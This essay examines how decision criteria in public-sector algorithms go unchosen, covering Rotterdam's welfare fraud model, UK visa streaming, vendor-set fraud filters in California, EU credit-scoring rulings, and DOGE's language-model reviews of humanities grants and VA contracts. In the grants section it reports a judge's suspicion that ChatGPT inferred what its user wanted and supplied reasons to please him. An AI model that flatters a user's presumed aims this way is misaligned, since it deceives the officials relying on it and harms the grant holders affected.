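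One of the model's variables stored each person's language as a number, with codes for 265 languages. Many people had the code 0, and Rotterdam admitted that it didn't know what this meant. These people were over-represented among the high scores, so the code itself may well have raised their scores. Empty fields could also affect the score. Caseworkers were less likely to fill in fields such as "attitude" for people who spoke little Dutch, and in one of the journalists' test profiles, leaving such fields empty slightly raised the score.

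The 315 variables didn't include race, ethnicity or place of birth, but about 20 of them concerned language. In the Netherlands, language is a fairly good guide to who has a migrant background, especially among people on welfare. To measure the effect, the journalists made two copies of the training data, gave everyone poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other, and changed nothing else. The model flagged people about 2.2 times as often when they had poor Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Rotterdam pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy, but it later accepted that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

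The city changed its selection of variables four times, but when Braun and colleagues compared the 2017-2018 list with the 2020-2021 list, 70 percent of the variables were the same, including gender and language.

Deleting the language columns might not have achieved much anyway. Several records of meetings with the city also showed whether someone had met the Dutch language requirement, and caseworkers often expected those who hadn't to take longer to find a job. A model without the language columns could have recovered much of the same information from these. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after internal assessments found bias that the city couldn't eliminate. According to the Pulitzer Center, outside auditors had also warned that some of the data could bias the results.

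The model's code contained a script to test whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it never used the script. France's social security agency has never audited its own model for bias either, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

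Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that examining the model's categories could have revealed its biases before the city started using it. This seems right for the language variables, since anyone reading the list could have asked what they were for. It is less plausible for the empty "attitude" field, whose effect the journalists found only by running the model.

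The city wouldn't say which people in the training data had committed fraud, so the journalists couldn't check whether the groups with higher scores committed it more often. They could show that poor Dutch raised a person's score, but not how often the model was wrong about people with poor Dutch. The model was not very accurate for anyone, and in the city's own evaluation it was only 50 percent better than picking people at random. Random checks in Rotterdam found violations 21 percent of the time. At that rate, about 31 of every 100 investigations chosen by the model would find a violation, and 69 would find nothing.

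### When past checks supply the labels

Rotterdam's labels came from 12,707 earlier investigations (PS News, 2023). The city had picked some people for investigation at random and others because of anonymous tips or because it was investigating a whole group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had a fraud label, compared with 21 percent in the random sample.

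The data included especially few young people. It had 52 people under 27, when it would have needed about 880 to match the city's welfare population. Whatever the model learned about people under 27 came from those 52, yet age was by far its most important variable, and younger people got higher scores.

Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and the new data included investigations that the model had prompted. This can create a feedback loop. A group with high scores gets more checks, and more checks uncover more violations, which become labels for the next model. Violations in groups that nobody checks never enter the data. The city also picked some people at random, which is the usual remedy for such loops. Only those cases could show how common violations were among all recipients.

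The UK visa streaming tool, which rated applicants red, amber or green, had a loop in its rules. The borders inspector's report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), describes how the tool sorted applications using a series of yes/no questions. Officers at the Croydon office were expected to decide 75 green visit applications a day but only 25 red ones. In the first two months of 2017, the office granted visas to 96 percent of green applicants, 81 percent of amber applicants and 49 percent of red applicants.

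Officers also faced less review when they agreed with the tool. Managers had to review decisions that went against the rating, such as granting a visa to a red-rated applicant, but refusing that applicant needed no special review. Bolt warned that officers might look for evidence to confirm the rating and that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool". Staff told him they understood it was only a guide. Yet when his inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the ratings to defend those decisions.

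The feedback loop involved the list of "suspect" nationalities, whose members automatically got a red rating. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, a nationality could be listed if it was associated with many "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstaying and working illegally.

Suppose the list covers every nationality with more than 100 refusals per 1,000 applications. Applicants from two countries are equally honest, but only the first country is on the list. Officers examine its applicants closely and refuse 200 in every 1,000. They check applicants from the second country quickly and refuse 40 in every 1,000, so neither country's status changes. Next year's figures will probably be similar, and officials will have new statistics to support the list.

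The campaign group that took the Home Office to court argued that this made the tool irrational, according to its lawyers in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). The Home Office withdrew the tool before a judge could rule. Nobody outside the department knows how strong the loop was. The difference between 96 and 49 percent doesn't measure it, because many red applications may really have been weaker, and some adverse events, such as overstaying, happen after an officer grants the visa.

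The ministerial authorisation behind the list set out how a country got onto it, so on paper the list was closer to a formal choice than anything in Rotterdam. But the minister seems less likely to have intended officers' own refusals to become evidence for more refusals.

The tool's successor may have a weaker version of the same loop. The next chief inspector, Neal (2023), reports in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that a list of nationalities came back into use in October 2021. A nationality now qualifies based on either the number of its citizens who claim asylum in the UK or its rate of refusals under two paragraphs of the immigration rules on false documents and statements. This is an improvement, since an officer's general doubts no longer count. But officers find more forgeries where they look harder, and forgeries in applications that nobody checked won't appear in any refusal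 rate. In one week at Croydon, the team that does extra checks found 80 to 100 forged documents in applications the new system had sent it.

Neal also found criteria that depended on how the data arrived. Some of the system's risk profiles searched application forms for place names. People spell these differently when they write them in another alphabet, so two applicants from the same town could end up in different queues. Another rule treated everyone in a certain age group as a simple case, but two of the risk profiles treated being in the same age group as a sign of risk. The published policy didn't mention this rule, and the Home Office had assessed its effect on equality at only one overseas application centre before extending it worldwide. The Home Office replied that its asylum data supported the general rule and that a subset of the group could still present a particular risk.

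The Home Office has since extended this kind of routing to other visas, including family reunion from April 2025. It has also started to use nationality more openly. In March 2026 it announced that it would refuse all student visa applications from nationals of Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar and Sudan. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the government made this change in the published immigration rules and justified it by citing a rise in asylum claims by people from those countries who had entered on visas.

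## Who sets the cut-offs and defaults in bought or reused systems?

A risk score affects nobody until an organisation decides which scores lead to a check, a delay or a refusal. The number of staff can determine this without managers having to debate it.

### Enough inspectors for 300 visits

Suppose the parking city's new model scores 10,000 permit claims from 0 to 100, and the inspectors have time for 300 visits. They start with the highest scores and get down to 80. The following year, the council pays for 600 visits. The mix of claims is the same, and the inspectors get down to 70. In both years, 500 of the 10,000 claims are false.

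| Visits | Cut-off | False claims found | Honest residents visited | Hit rate | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80 | 150 | 150 | 50% | 350 |
| 600 | 70 | 225 | 375 | 37.5% | 275 |

The extra 300 visits uncover 75 more false claims and delay the permits of 225 more honest residents. That is three honest residents delayed for each false claim found, compared with one in the first 300 visits. The extra visits may be worth it, but the council voted only on inspectors' salaries. Its vote also meant that a resident with a score of 74 would have to wait for her permit, which nobody had discussed. Rotterdam may have arrived at its top-tenth cut-off in much the same way.

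This kind of cut-off also depends on who else applies. If a new block of flats brings in 100 claims with scores above 90, a resident who scores 81 may drop out of the top 300 even though nothing about her has changed.

In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) mathematically analyse services that give places to people in order of priority. Places go first to everyone in the highest categories. In the category where places run out, each person's chance is the number of places left divided by the number of people in that category. Everyone in lower categories gets nothing. They prove that the ratio between two groups' chances can grow without limit as places become scarcer, even if nobody treats the groups differently within a category.

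The same arithmetic applies to inspections. Say that half of the 10,000 claimants rent, and that renters make 240 of the top 300 claims and 150 of the next 300. With 300 visits, the city inspects 4.8 percent of renters and 1.2 percent of owners, so renters are four times as likely to be inspected. With 600 visits, the figures are 7.8 and 4.2 percent, and renters are less than twice as likely. The gap is 3.6 percentage points in both years. Although the model hasn't changed, an auditor could report that the disparity had roughly halved, based on the ratio, or that it had stayed the same, based on the gap.

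Capacity is still a good reason for a cut-off, because when an agency flags more people than it can check, those people have to wait. *The 2022-23 Budget*, from California's Legislative Analyst's Office, describes the backlog that built up early in the pandemic at the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits. EDD could process about 2,000 claims a day by hand but was sending 24,000 a day to manual processing, and by September 2020 some 1.7 million claims were waiting. Staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review. According to CalMatters (2023), the reasons for manual review included nicknames, hyphenated surnames and addresses too long for the database.

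The parking city's problem is that nobody has decided what score justifies a visit. The head of parking could set a minimum score, say 75, and rule out visits below it even when inspectors have time to spare, but she would have to give a reason for choosing 75.

### Buying the settings with the software

Most AI tools that governments adopt come from outside suppliers, as Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024) note in a study of how American cities buy them. The software may arrive with its cut-offs already set.

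Thomson Reuters sells benefit agencies a fraud detection tool, whose names have included FraudCaster and Fraud Detect, that it acquired with the company Pondera in 2020. *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), which the privacy group EPIC sent to the US Federal Trade Commission, describes some of the settings in a design document for Washington, DC. The tool raised an alert if someone on benefits travelled 25 miles or more to shop at a big-box store, or asked for their card balance 12 or more times in a year. It then turned the alerts into a risk score from 0 to 100.

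Checking a balance once a month sounds like ordinary budgeting. There may be evidence that it predicts fraud, but the city's human services department told EPIC it had no documents on testing the tool's accuracy. EPIC is a campaigning organisation and its complaint is not a regulator's finding, but the settings come from Pondera's own document.

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that designing a system involves policy choices, such as whether to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cheats. US federal agencies normally have to follow a public procedure when they make general rules, but contracts are exempt. Procurement law's own extensive requirements concern matters such as price and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase. An agency can therefore buy a system containing a policy that it would have had to defend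 if its own staff had written it.

One of their examples is COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. Wisconsin used it in sentencing. The state explained that the software compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender, but the courts never established how gender affected the scores. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had deliberated about how to use gender, and concluded that it had left the matter to the vendor. Wisconsin also hadn't tested the software on its own population, although a report to the state had stressed the need to do so.

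For a study, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied its algorithm along with details of how it was developed. In most cases, the agency's documents indicated that it didn't have access to the algorithm.

Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that governments "play no role in setting important policy" when they buy these systems. California's experience was messier.

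### California's fraud filters

In December 2020, EDD hired Thomson Reuters to screen nearly 10 million claims from earlier in the pandemic. The screening identified 1.1 million as potentially fraudulent, and EDD stopped paying all of them without notifying anyone first. People had to verify their identity through a company called ID.me to restart their payments, or EDD would close their accounts permanently. At least 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims were legitimate, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

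Staff numbers did little to limit this exercise because claimants had to clear themselves. EDD's reviewers could handle only a few thousand claims a day, but flagging another 100,000 people added relatively little to the department's work.

The remaining half a million claims were not all fraudulent. By mid-February 2021, about 454,000 people had never opened the email telling them to verify their identity, 71,000 had given up or failed, and EDD knew or suspected fraud in 67,000 cases, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. Identity thieves had reason not to reply, but so did some honest people whose benefits had already run out. EDD later credited the tool with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020, more than the number of stopped claims that nobody verified, though that total may include claims flagged outside the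 1.1 million.

Accounts of who set the flags differ. The California Employment Development Department (EDD) told the California State Auditor that Thomson Reuters (TR) was reviewing its data against "industry-standards fraud measures". According to TPG Online Daily, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services attributed the criteria to the company's advice. But EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment*, a report to the legislature, refers to work products "defined by EDD with technical guidance from TR". EDD's director, Nancy Farias, told CalMatters that the department had followed advice from other states and chosen aggressive settings, "on the high end" of the technology's range.

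These statements fit together if Thomson Reuters supplied most of the rules and EDD chose how strictly to apply them. In that case EDD's choice was probably deliberate, since criminals were stealing billions of dollars from the programme at the time. But EDD was badly placed to know what "high" would mean for claimants. In its assessment, which covers the period to the end of 2022, it was still planning to ask for new contract terms giving it full access to the information it needed to evaluate the tool.

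The assessment shows how a buyer can examine a product without examining its criteria. EDD and its consultants checked the tool for eight features, such as a scorecard and street-level maps, and found all of them. They also compared its alerts with EDD's final decisions on two samples of claims, but the published version gives no error rates. State law allows EDD to keep such details confidential.

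In January 2022, EDD and Thomson Reuters recalibrated the rules. EDD reported that the alerts now affected fewer legitimate claimants and remained as effective against fraud. If that's correct, the old settings had been flagging some legitimate claimants without reducing fraud any further.

The tool is still in use. Its entry in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2025) describes how it sorts claims into high, medium and low risk, using business rules "driven by the unemployment insurance code". EDD uses the results to help decide when to ask claimants for more information. It reports that people review all of the output, and that it works with the vendor to "fine-tune models and logic". The entry gives no cut-off between high and medium risk, and doesn't name anyone who approved one. On bias, EDD promises a thorough analysis if it detects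 any, but describes no specific test that would detect it. (The department had reported no high-risk systems at all for the previous inventory, according to CalMatters.)

### Borrowed scores

A cut-off can also come from people who had nothing to do with building or buying the system. Suppose the parking city's housing office finds the permit scores in a shared database. It wants to know which council tenants have secretly moved out, so it investigates every tenant whose permit claim scored 70 or more. The parking team, unaware of this, retrains its model. The new version scores all claims higher, and 1,200 reach 70 instead of 600. The inspectors don't notice, because they still visit the top 600 in order. The housing office now has about twice as many tenants to investigate, and may well conclude that fraud is rising.

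In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google used the term "undeclared consumers" for systems like the housing office's, which use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge. Engineers working to a deadline tend to take the most convenient signal, and unless access is restricted, they don't have to ask permission. The maintainers then can't safely improve the model, because they don't know what else depends on it. Sculley and colleagues were writing about software maintenance, not fairness, and they drew on experience rather than a count of cases. Their remedies, access restrictions and strict service agreements, would suit the parking city too. The housing office would have to ask for the scores, and someone could then explain that the scores measure something else.

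Sometimes an organisation changes the purpose of its own system. Iowa's unemployment agency bought the Pondera tool in 2014, ostensibly to detect fraud. According to EPIC, records that the researcher Virginia Eubanks obtained showed the agency was using it to pursue overpayments. An overpayment can result from the agency's own mistake. In one case, the agency approved a man's benefits, reversed its decision after his former employer objected, and used the tool to start recovering the money. He was flagged for fraud but appealed, and the agency eventually agreed that he had been eligible.

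Sellers may try to rule out such uses. EPIC notes that Thomson Reuters told customers on its Fraud Detect web page not to use the product as a factor in deciding eligibility for government benefits, but California's inventory entry describes requests for information "to help determine unemployment insurance eligibility". For the people whose payments stopped in 2020 until they verified their identity, there would have been little difference between a request for documents and a decision on eligibility, though the company could argue that the two are distinct.

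European law partly addresses this division of responsibility. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejected this argument because it would leave a gap in the applicant's protection. The lender generally can't explain the score, and the agency, which can, would have no duty to do so.

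So a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor SCHUFA score almost always led to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Boardman and Lölfing write in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with the EU's restriction on automated decisions. The restriction has exceptions, and the Court left the German court to decide whether one covered SCHUFA.

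Under this test, an agency's legal position depends on how its customers use the score. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a law firm's note, predicts that agencies will ask lenders for assurances that they don't rely heavily on scores. This at least gives agencies a reason to find out who uses their scores and how. But a lender can sign such an assurance while its loan officers keep refusing everyone who scores below a certain number.

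In February 2025, the Court built on that ruling in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that an agency could explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. An applicant could use such an explanation to discover a criterion, but she might not learn why anyone had chosen it.

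### What a buyer needs from the contract

Agencies have good reasons to buy shared products. A supplier with many customers sees far more fraud than any one agency does, and when it corrects a mistake for one customer, it can correct it for all. According to EPIC, Thomson Reuters' tool has customers among agencies in at least 42 states. A small agency could hardly afford to build and test its own.

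California's figures offer some evidence that replacing bought software with an agency's old practices can make matters worse. EDD's manual reviews found one fraud in every 500 flagged claims. Among the 1.1 million claims from the Thomson Reuters screening, EDD had identified 67,000 known or suspected frauds by February 2021, or about 6 percent, which is 30 times the manual rate. The comparison is rough because the two reviews covered different claims and counted fraud differently.

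But wide use doesn't guarantee testing, and a nationwide test can miss a local problem. Mulligan and Bamberger describe a fraud detection system that the US Department of Agriculture used to monitor shops that accept food stamps. In 2002 the department disqualified several shops serving mainly Muslim East African communities, partly because customers made large purchases minutes apart and often spent round-dollar amounts. A reporter found ordinary explanations for these patterns: women shopped together, families without cars bought in bulk, and customers ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than by the pound.

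Shared products can also spread a bad setting. EDD was following other states' advice when it turned its filters up.

An agency needs control of the settings to benefit from a supplier's experience without adopting its policies. The contract should list every cut-off and default, with the supplier's evidence for each, and let the agency change them. Someone at the agency can then approve the 25-mile setting, choose another distance, or switch the alert off.

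The buyer also needs notice of changes. Pondera's design document for Washington, DC describes a scoring algorithm that the company would "continually fine tune" after installation, so approving the settings once would not be enough. WaTech's *Automated Decision Systems Procurement and Use Guidance* (2023), written for Washington State agencies, warns that new releases can change a system's behavior and risks, and recommends fresh testing and assessment after any substantive change. The most useful notice for the city in the parking example would list the residents whom the new version would treat differently, and would arrive while the city could still refuse the update.

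Finally, the buyer needs to be able to test the system on its own cases, which doesn't necessarily require the source code. An agency could submit old claims whose outcomes it already knows, including some picked at random, and compare the error rates for different groups. It could also change one detail of a claim at a time, as the journalists did with language in Rotterdam. If the contract forbids such tests, or sets a high fee for each one, the agency has to rely on the supplier's word.

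Jon Coss, who ran the supplier Pondera before joining Thomson Reuters, has argued that disclosing how these systems work would help fraudsters. That is a fair reason not to publish every threshold, but a weak one for withholding them from the agency that stops people's payments, because the agency could keep them confidential, as EDD already does with its own methods.

These terms are easier to get before signing the contract. EDD began requesting information about the tool in 2021, after it had used the results to stop 1.1 million claims. In its *Fraud Tools Assessment*, signed in February 2025, the department was still trying to identify the limitations in what Thomson Reuters had told it about the algorithms and business rules.

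## What happens when the criteria are written in a prompt?

EDD struggled to find out which rules its supplier's software applied. With a language model, the instructions are often easy to find, because a member of staff wrote them as a prompt in ordinary English. A colleague can read the prompt in a minute, but can't tell from it how the model will interpret a word like "relevant" or "essential".

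### One word, two policies

Suppose the parking city reserves some permits for residents who need a car for essential journeys. Residents explain their need in a letter, and an official gives each letter to a language model and asks whether the resident needs a car for essential journeys, yes or no. The official might have meant either of two policies, or might never have considered which one she meant.

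| Letter from | If "essential" means work or medical care | If "essential" means journeys that no bus can do |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse whose shift ends after the last bus | Yes | Yes |
| A man who drives his mother to dialysis along a direct bus route | Yes | No |
| A grandfather who visits his family in a village without buses | No | Yes |
| A student who drives two stops to the gym | No | No |

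The model has to answer every letter, so it gives the word some meaning each time, and that meaning can vary. It might approve the man because dialysis is medical and the grandfather because his village has no bus, although no single policy in the table would approve both. A programmer coding this rule would have had to choose one meaning for everyone, as the policy officer did with "temporary", but a prompt can be used without anyone noticing that the word is ambiguous.

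Prompts are also easy to change. If the model approves more residents than there are permits, a team leader can add "Be strict" to the prompt and save the text file, without searching through old code or releasing new software. The model then assesses the next letter by a different criterion.

### The humanities grants

In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds research, museums and public programmes, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued. McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the federal court's ruling, describes how the government chose which grants to end.

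President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities reviewed the grants made under President Biden and rated their connection to DEI and related topics as low, medium, high or not applicable. Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new unit in the President's executive office, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, used ChatGPT to recheck grants that staff had marked "not applicable".

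Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he acknowledged that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

The words "at all" set a very low threshold, since even a project that criticised DEI would relate to it. ChatGPT classified the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as related to DEI, on the grounds that the work would celebrate the architecture and culture of the period. It did the same for the digitisation of old Boston Pops concerts and a new edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. That is possible, but the words "at all" could be enough to explain many of these answers.

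Fox had earlier searched the descriptions for keywords such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot". This was cruder than asking ChatGPT, but easier to criticise because anyone can see from a list of keywords which groups it singles out. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, points out in its summary of *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* that DOGE ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual". The ChatGPT prompt named no groups, so its effect on them showed up only in ChatGPT's answers.

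ChatGPT did not receive the grant applications or the expert reviews of them, and neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read them. According to McMahon, DOGE identified 1,057 grants as related to DEI and ended them for that reason alone. The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's earlier ratings, so ChatGPT's answers may not account for all 1,057 terminations.

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an intermediate step, but the government couldn't name a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asked DOGE to spare projects where the stated reason showed no connection to DEI, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE sent out the termination letters under McDonald's name, though nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote the reasons. When lawyers later showed him some of those reasons, he agreed that they didn't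 justify ending the grants.

Fox chose the wording of this criterion, but he had no authority to set it. Congress gave power over these grants to the NEH's chair, who must take advice from an expert council, and gave DOGE none. Fox and Cavanaugh were in their twenties and had never worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects. Congress had also told the NEH to support work that reflects the country's diversity, but under the prompt, reflecting that diversity counted against a project.

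In May 2026 the court ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had acted without legal authority. The government had argued that any discrimination against particular viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected that argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". The case is now before a federal appeals court.

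### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In March 2025, DOGE sent a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans and pays them benefits. The President had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Lavingia had no experience in health care or government. He finished the first version of a script on his second day, using AI to help write the code. The script used a language model to decide whether each contract was "munchable", meaning the VA could do without it.

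ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces much of the prompt, which was far longer than Fox's and contained many examples. Two lines mattered most. One marked contracts as munchable if they were "Multiple layers removed from veterans care", and the other if VA employees could easily take over the services. Lavingia didn't explain how to count layers, or how the model could determine what VA employees had the time and skill to do. In a third of cases, the model's stated reason was that VA employees could do the work. At the time, the VA had a hiring freeze and planned to cut about 80,000 jobs.

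The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. The script also used the model to extract each contract's value, although public databases already held the correct figures. The model put about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors.

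The model labelled one contract munchable because it found no evidence of direct patient care, although it had found none of the requested details at all. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The prompt that ProPublica published protects the maintenance of critical medical equipment, but has no rule for documents in which the model finds none of the requested details. The model in effect treated missing information as a reason to cut the contract, whereas a clerk would probably have asked for the file.

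The model also broke rules that Lavingia did write. The prompt exempted a long list of audits, including checks on medical billing, yet the model flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services", a category that the prompt marked for cutting. Conventional software applies a correctly coded exception every time, but writing an exception into a prompt only makes the model more likely to follow it.

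The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top. He told ProPublica that no contract ended without human review and that he would never recommend running his code and following its output. The VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff had reviewed the decisions several times. By June 2025, reporters had found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the listed contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments.

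The quality of the review is harder to judge. VA staff told reporters that in DOGE's contract reviews before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. One internal email limited each defence to 255 characters.

At the request of two senators, the VA's inspector general examined the cancellations and reported in September 2026 on 2,210 contracts or parts of contracts (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The VA had ended 435 of them, worth about $1.1 billion, and had kept or reinstated the rest. It had originally reported a total of $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). The inspector general found that the VA had generally followed the rules for ending contracts, although some staff had only hours to do hundreds of reviews (Heckman, 2026, *VA’s contracting crackdown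 gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*).

Some of the 435 may not have been on Lavingia's list. But four in five of the contracts survived, which suggests that VA officials had more say than McDonald had at the NEH. Unlike Fox, Lavingia doesn't seem to have taken a decision that belonged to someone else, but he didn't know enough about hospitals to write the criteria.

### Small changes in wording

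Lavingia's prompt also shows how quickly criteria can accumulate. One part listed clarifications, numbered 2, 3 and 4, that he had added after errors in earlier runs. "I don't know why it starts with a 2," he told ProPublica, and guessed that he had disagreed with one of the points. He thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that a previous version wasn't aggressive enough. All the clarifications dealt with contracts that the model had failed to flag, and none with contracts it had flagged by mistake, so evidently only complaints about missed cuts reached the prompt.

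The effect of any one line in the prompt is hard to know. The in-house reason appeared in a third of cases, but deleting that line would not necessarily have saved a third of the contracts, because the model could have produced another reason. Measuring the line's effect would require running the script with and without it on the same contracts.

The parking city could test a change to its prompt on old letters. Suppose it has 400, and the model approves 240 of them. The official changes "essential" to "necessary" in the prompt, and the model again approves 240. When she compares the results letter by letter, she finds that the model now rejects 30 letters it had approved and approves 30 it had rejected. The new wording has changed the answers to 60 letters, or 15 percent.

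Some of those changes may be due to chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. So the official should also run the original prompt twice. If 20 answers differ between the two identical runs, the new word probably explains only about 40 of the 60 changes. She can use the same method when the supplier replaces the model, because a new version may apply "essential" differently even if the prompt hasn't changed. If the model compares several letters at once, she should also shuffle them to see whether the order affects who gets a permit.

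Such tests have to use the organisation's own cases. Both DOGE prompts left DEI undefined, but the term led to hundreds of cancelled grants at the NEH, while the VA's model flagged very few contracts for it. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first pages of a contract were unlikely to mention anything related to DEI. Descriptions of humanities projects often discuss history, culture and identity. Someone who read only the prompts could easily have missed this difference.

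### A test on job applications

Prompts can also affect who gets a job interview. In spring 2025, a California State University campus began developing a customised GPT, a language model with standing instructions for a particular task, to help check job applications. It was meant to identify candidates who met the minimum qualifications for a post, which would help determine who advanced. The university dropped the project in October 2025. The project's entry in the state inventory published by the California Department of Technology gives no reason.

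Some minimum qualifications are objective, such as holding a nursing licence. But a requirement like "three years of relevant experience" leaves the model to decide whether running a school library counts as experience for a job in a university archive. The university hoped for better "efficiency, accuracy, and fairness". The entry doesn't include instructions for how the model was to judge qualifications, or any test of its accuracy.

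The entry lists the data involved as names, addresses, phone numbers or dates of birth, and does not mention education or work history. A tool that checks qualifications would presumably need education and work history, so the odd list may be a result of the state's survey form. If the model did see names and birth dates, someone should have asked why, because they can reveal people's ethnicity and age and have little to do with their qualifications.

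The only safeguard in the entry is "Human review". How much this protects applicants depends on which applications people review. If staff read only applications the model passed, they can catch an unqualified candidate but will never see a qualified one whom the model rejected. Nothing in the entry suggests that the tool treated anyone unfairly, and it may never have affected a real applicant.

### What an organisation has to keep

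Prompts are arguably easier to inspect than old code. Unlike Deloitte's reviewers in Australia, the experts who read Lavingia's prompt could point to vague terms and conflicting instructions line by line. He had published his code in late March 2025, and VA contractors then wrote to ask him why they had lost their contracts or how to avoid losing them.

People can inspect a prompt only if someone keeps it and hands it over. In the NEH case, the government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision. They contained neither the criteria for choosing grants nor any mention of ChatGPT. After the court ordered it to complete the record, the government produced about 3,700 more documents. The plaintiffs could then show what Fox had asked ChatGPT, what text it had received and what it had answered, largely because he had worked in spreadsheets that survived.

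California's Department of Cannabis Control is developing a tool that uses an OpenAI model to judge whether a product's packaging appeals to children, which state regulations restrict. The prompt refers directly to the regulations, so its criteria are easier to trace than those in either DOGE prompt. But the prompt alone would not show whether the model judges packaging as inspectors do. According to the California Department of Technology, staff compared the tool's answers with inspectors' on hundreds of images and found them "very comparable", though the entry gives no figures. The department plans quarterly reviews to check for drift in the model's behaviour.

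However, the tool stores neither the images nor its answers. If a business complained that the tool had passed its packaging a month before an inspector objected, staff could review the packaging again, but they couldn't check what result the tool gave or why. Deleting everything protects privacy, but a photograph of a packet of sweets contains little private information.

An organisation therefore has to keep every version of the prompt with the dates it was in use, the exact version of the model and its settings, and each output with the input exactly as the model received it. For the VA's contracts, that input was the first 10,000 characters. An auditor who had the whole ceiling-lift contract would see the sentence calling the lifts critical safety devices and wonder why it hadn't affected the output, when the model had never received it. With these records, the auditor can rerun a case,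 change one word and compare the answers. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the stored outputs may be the only evidence of how it interpreted the prompt.

Even a complete log won't record why someone chose the wording. It could have preserved the missing first item in Lavingia's list of clarifications, but not his reason for removing it, which he would have had to write down separately.

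## Is "nobody chose it" true, or an excuse?

An organisation that says nobody chose a criterion may be right. For example, the temporary programmer who gave renters 10 points to test a screen tells her team leader that the number is a placeholder. A tester confirms that the software adds up the points correctly, the head of parking reads the tester's report and approves the launch, and the inspectors visit the addresses on their list. They all do their jobs reasonably well, and none of them decides that renters deserve more suspicion.

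In 1980 the American political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". Because so many officials contribute to a government policy, he argued, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He still wanted to judge each official by what that person contributed, and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where teams write the software and everyone expects a few bugs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, she was concerned with accountability, or having to answer for what happened, which is different from legal liability. The head of parking can owe renters an explanation even if she isn't to blame.

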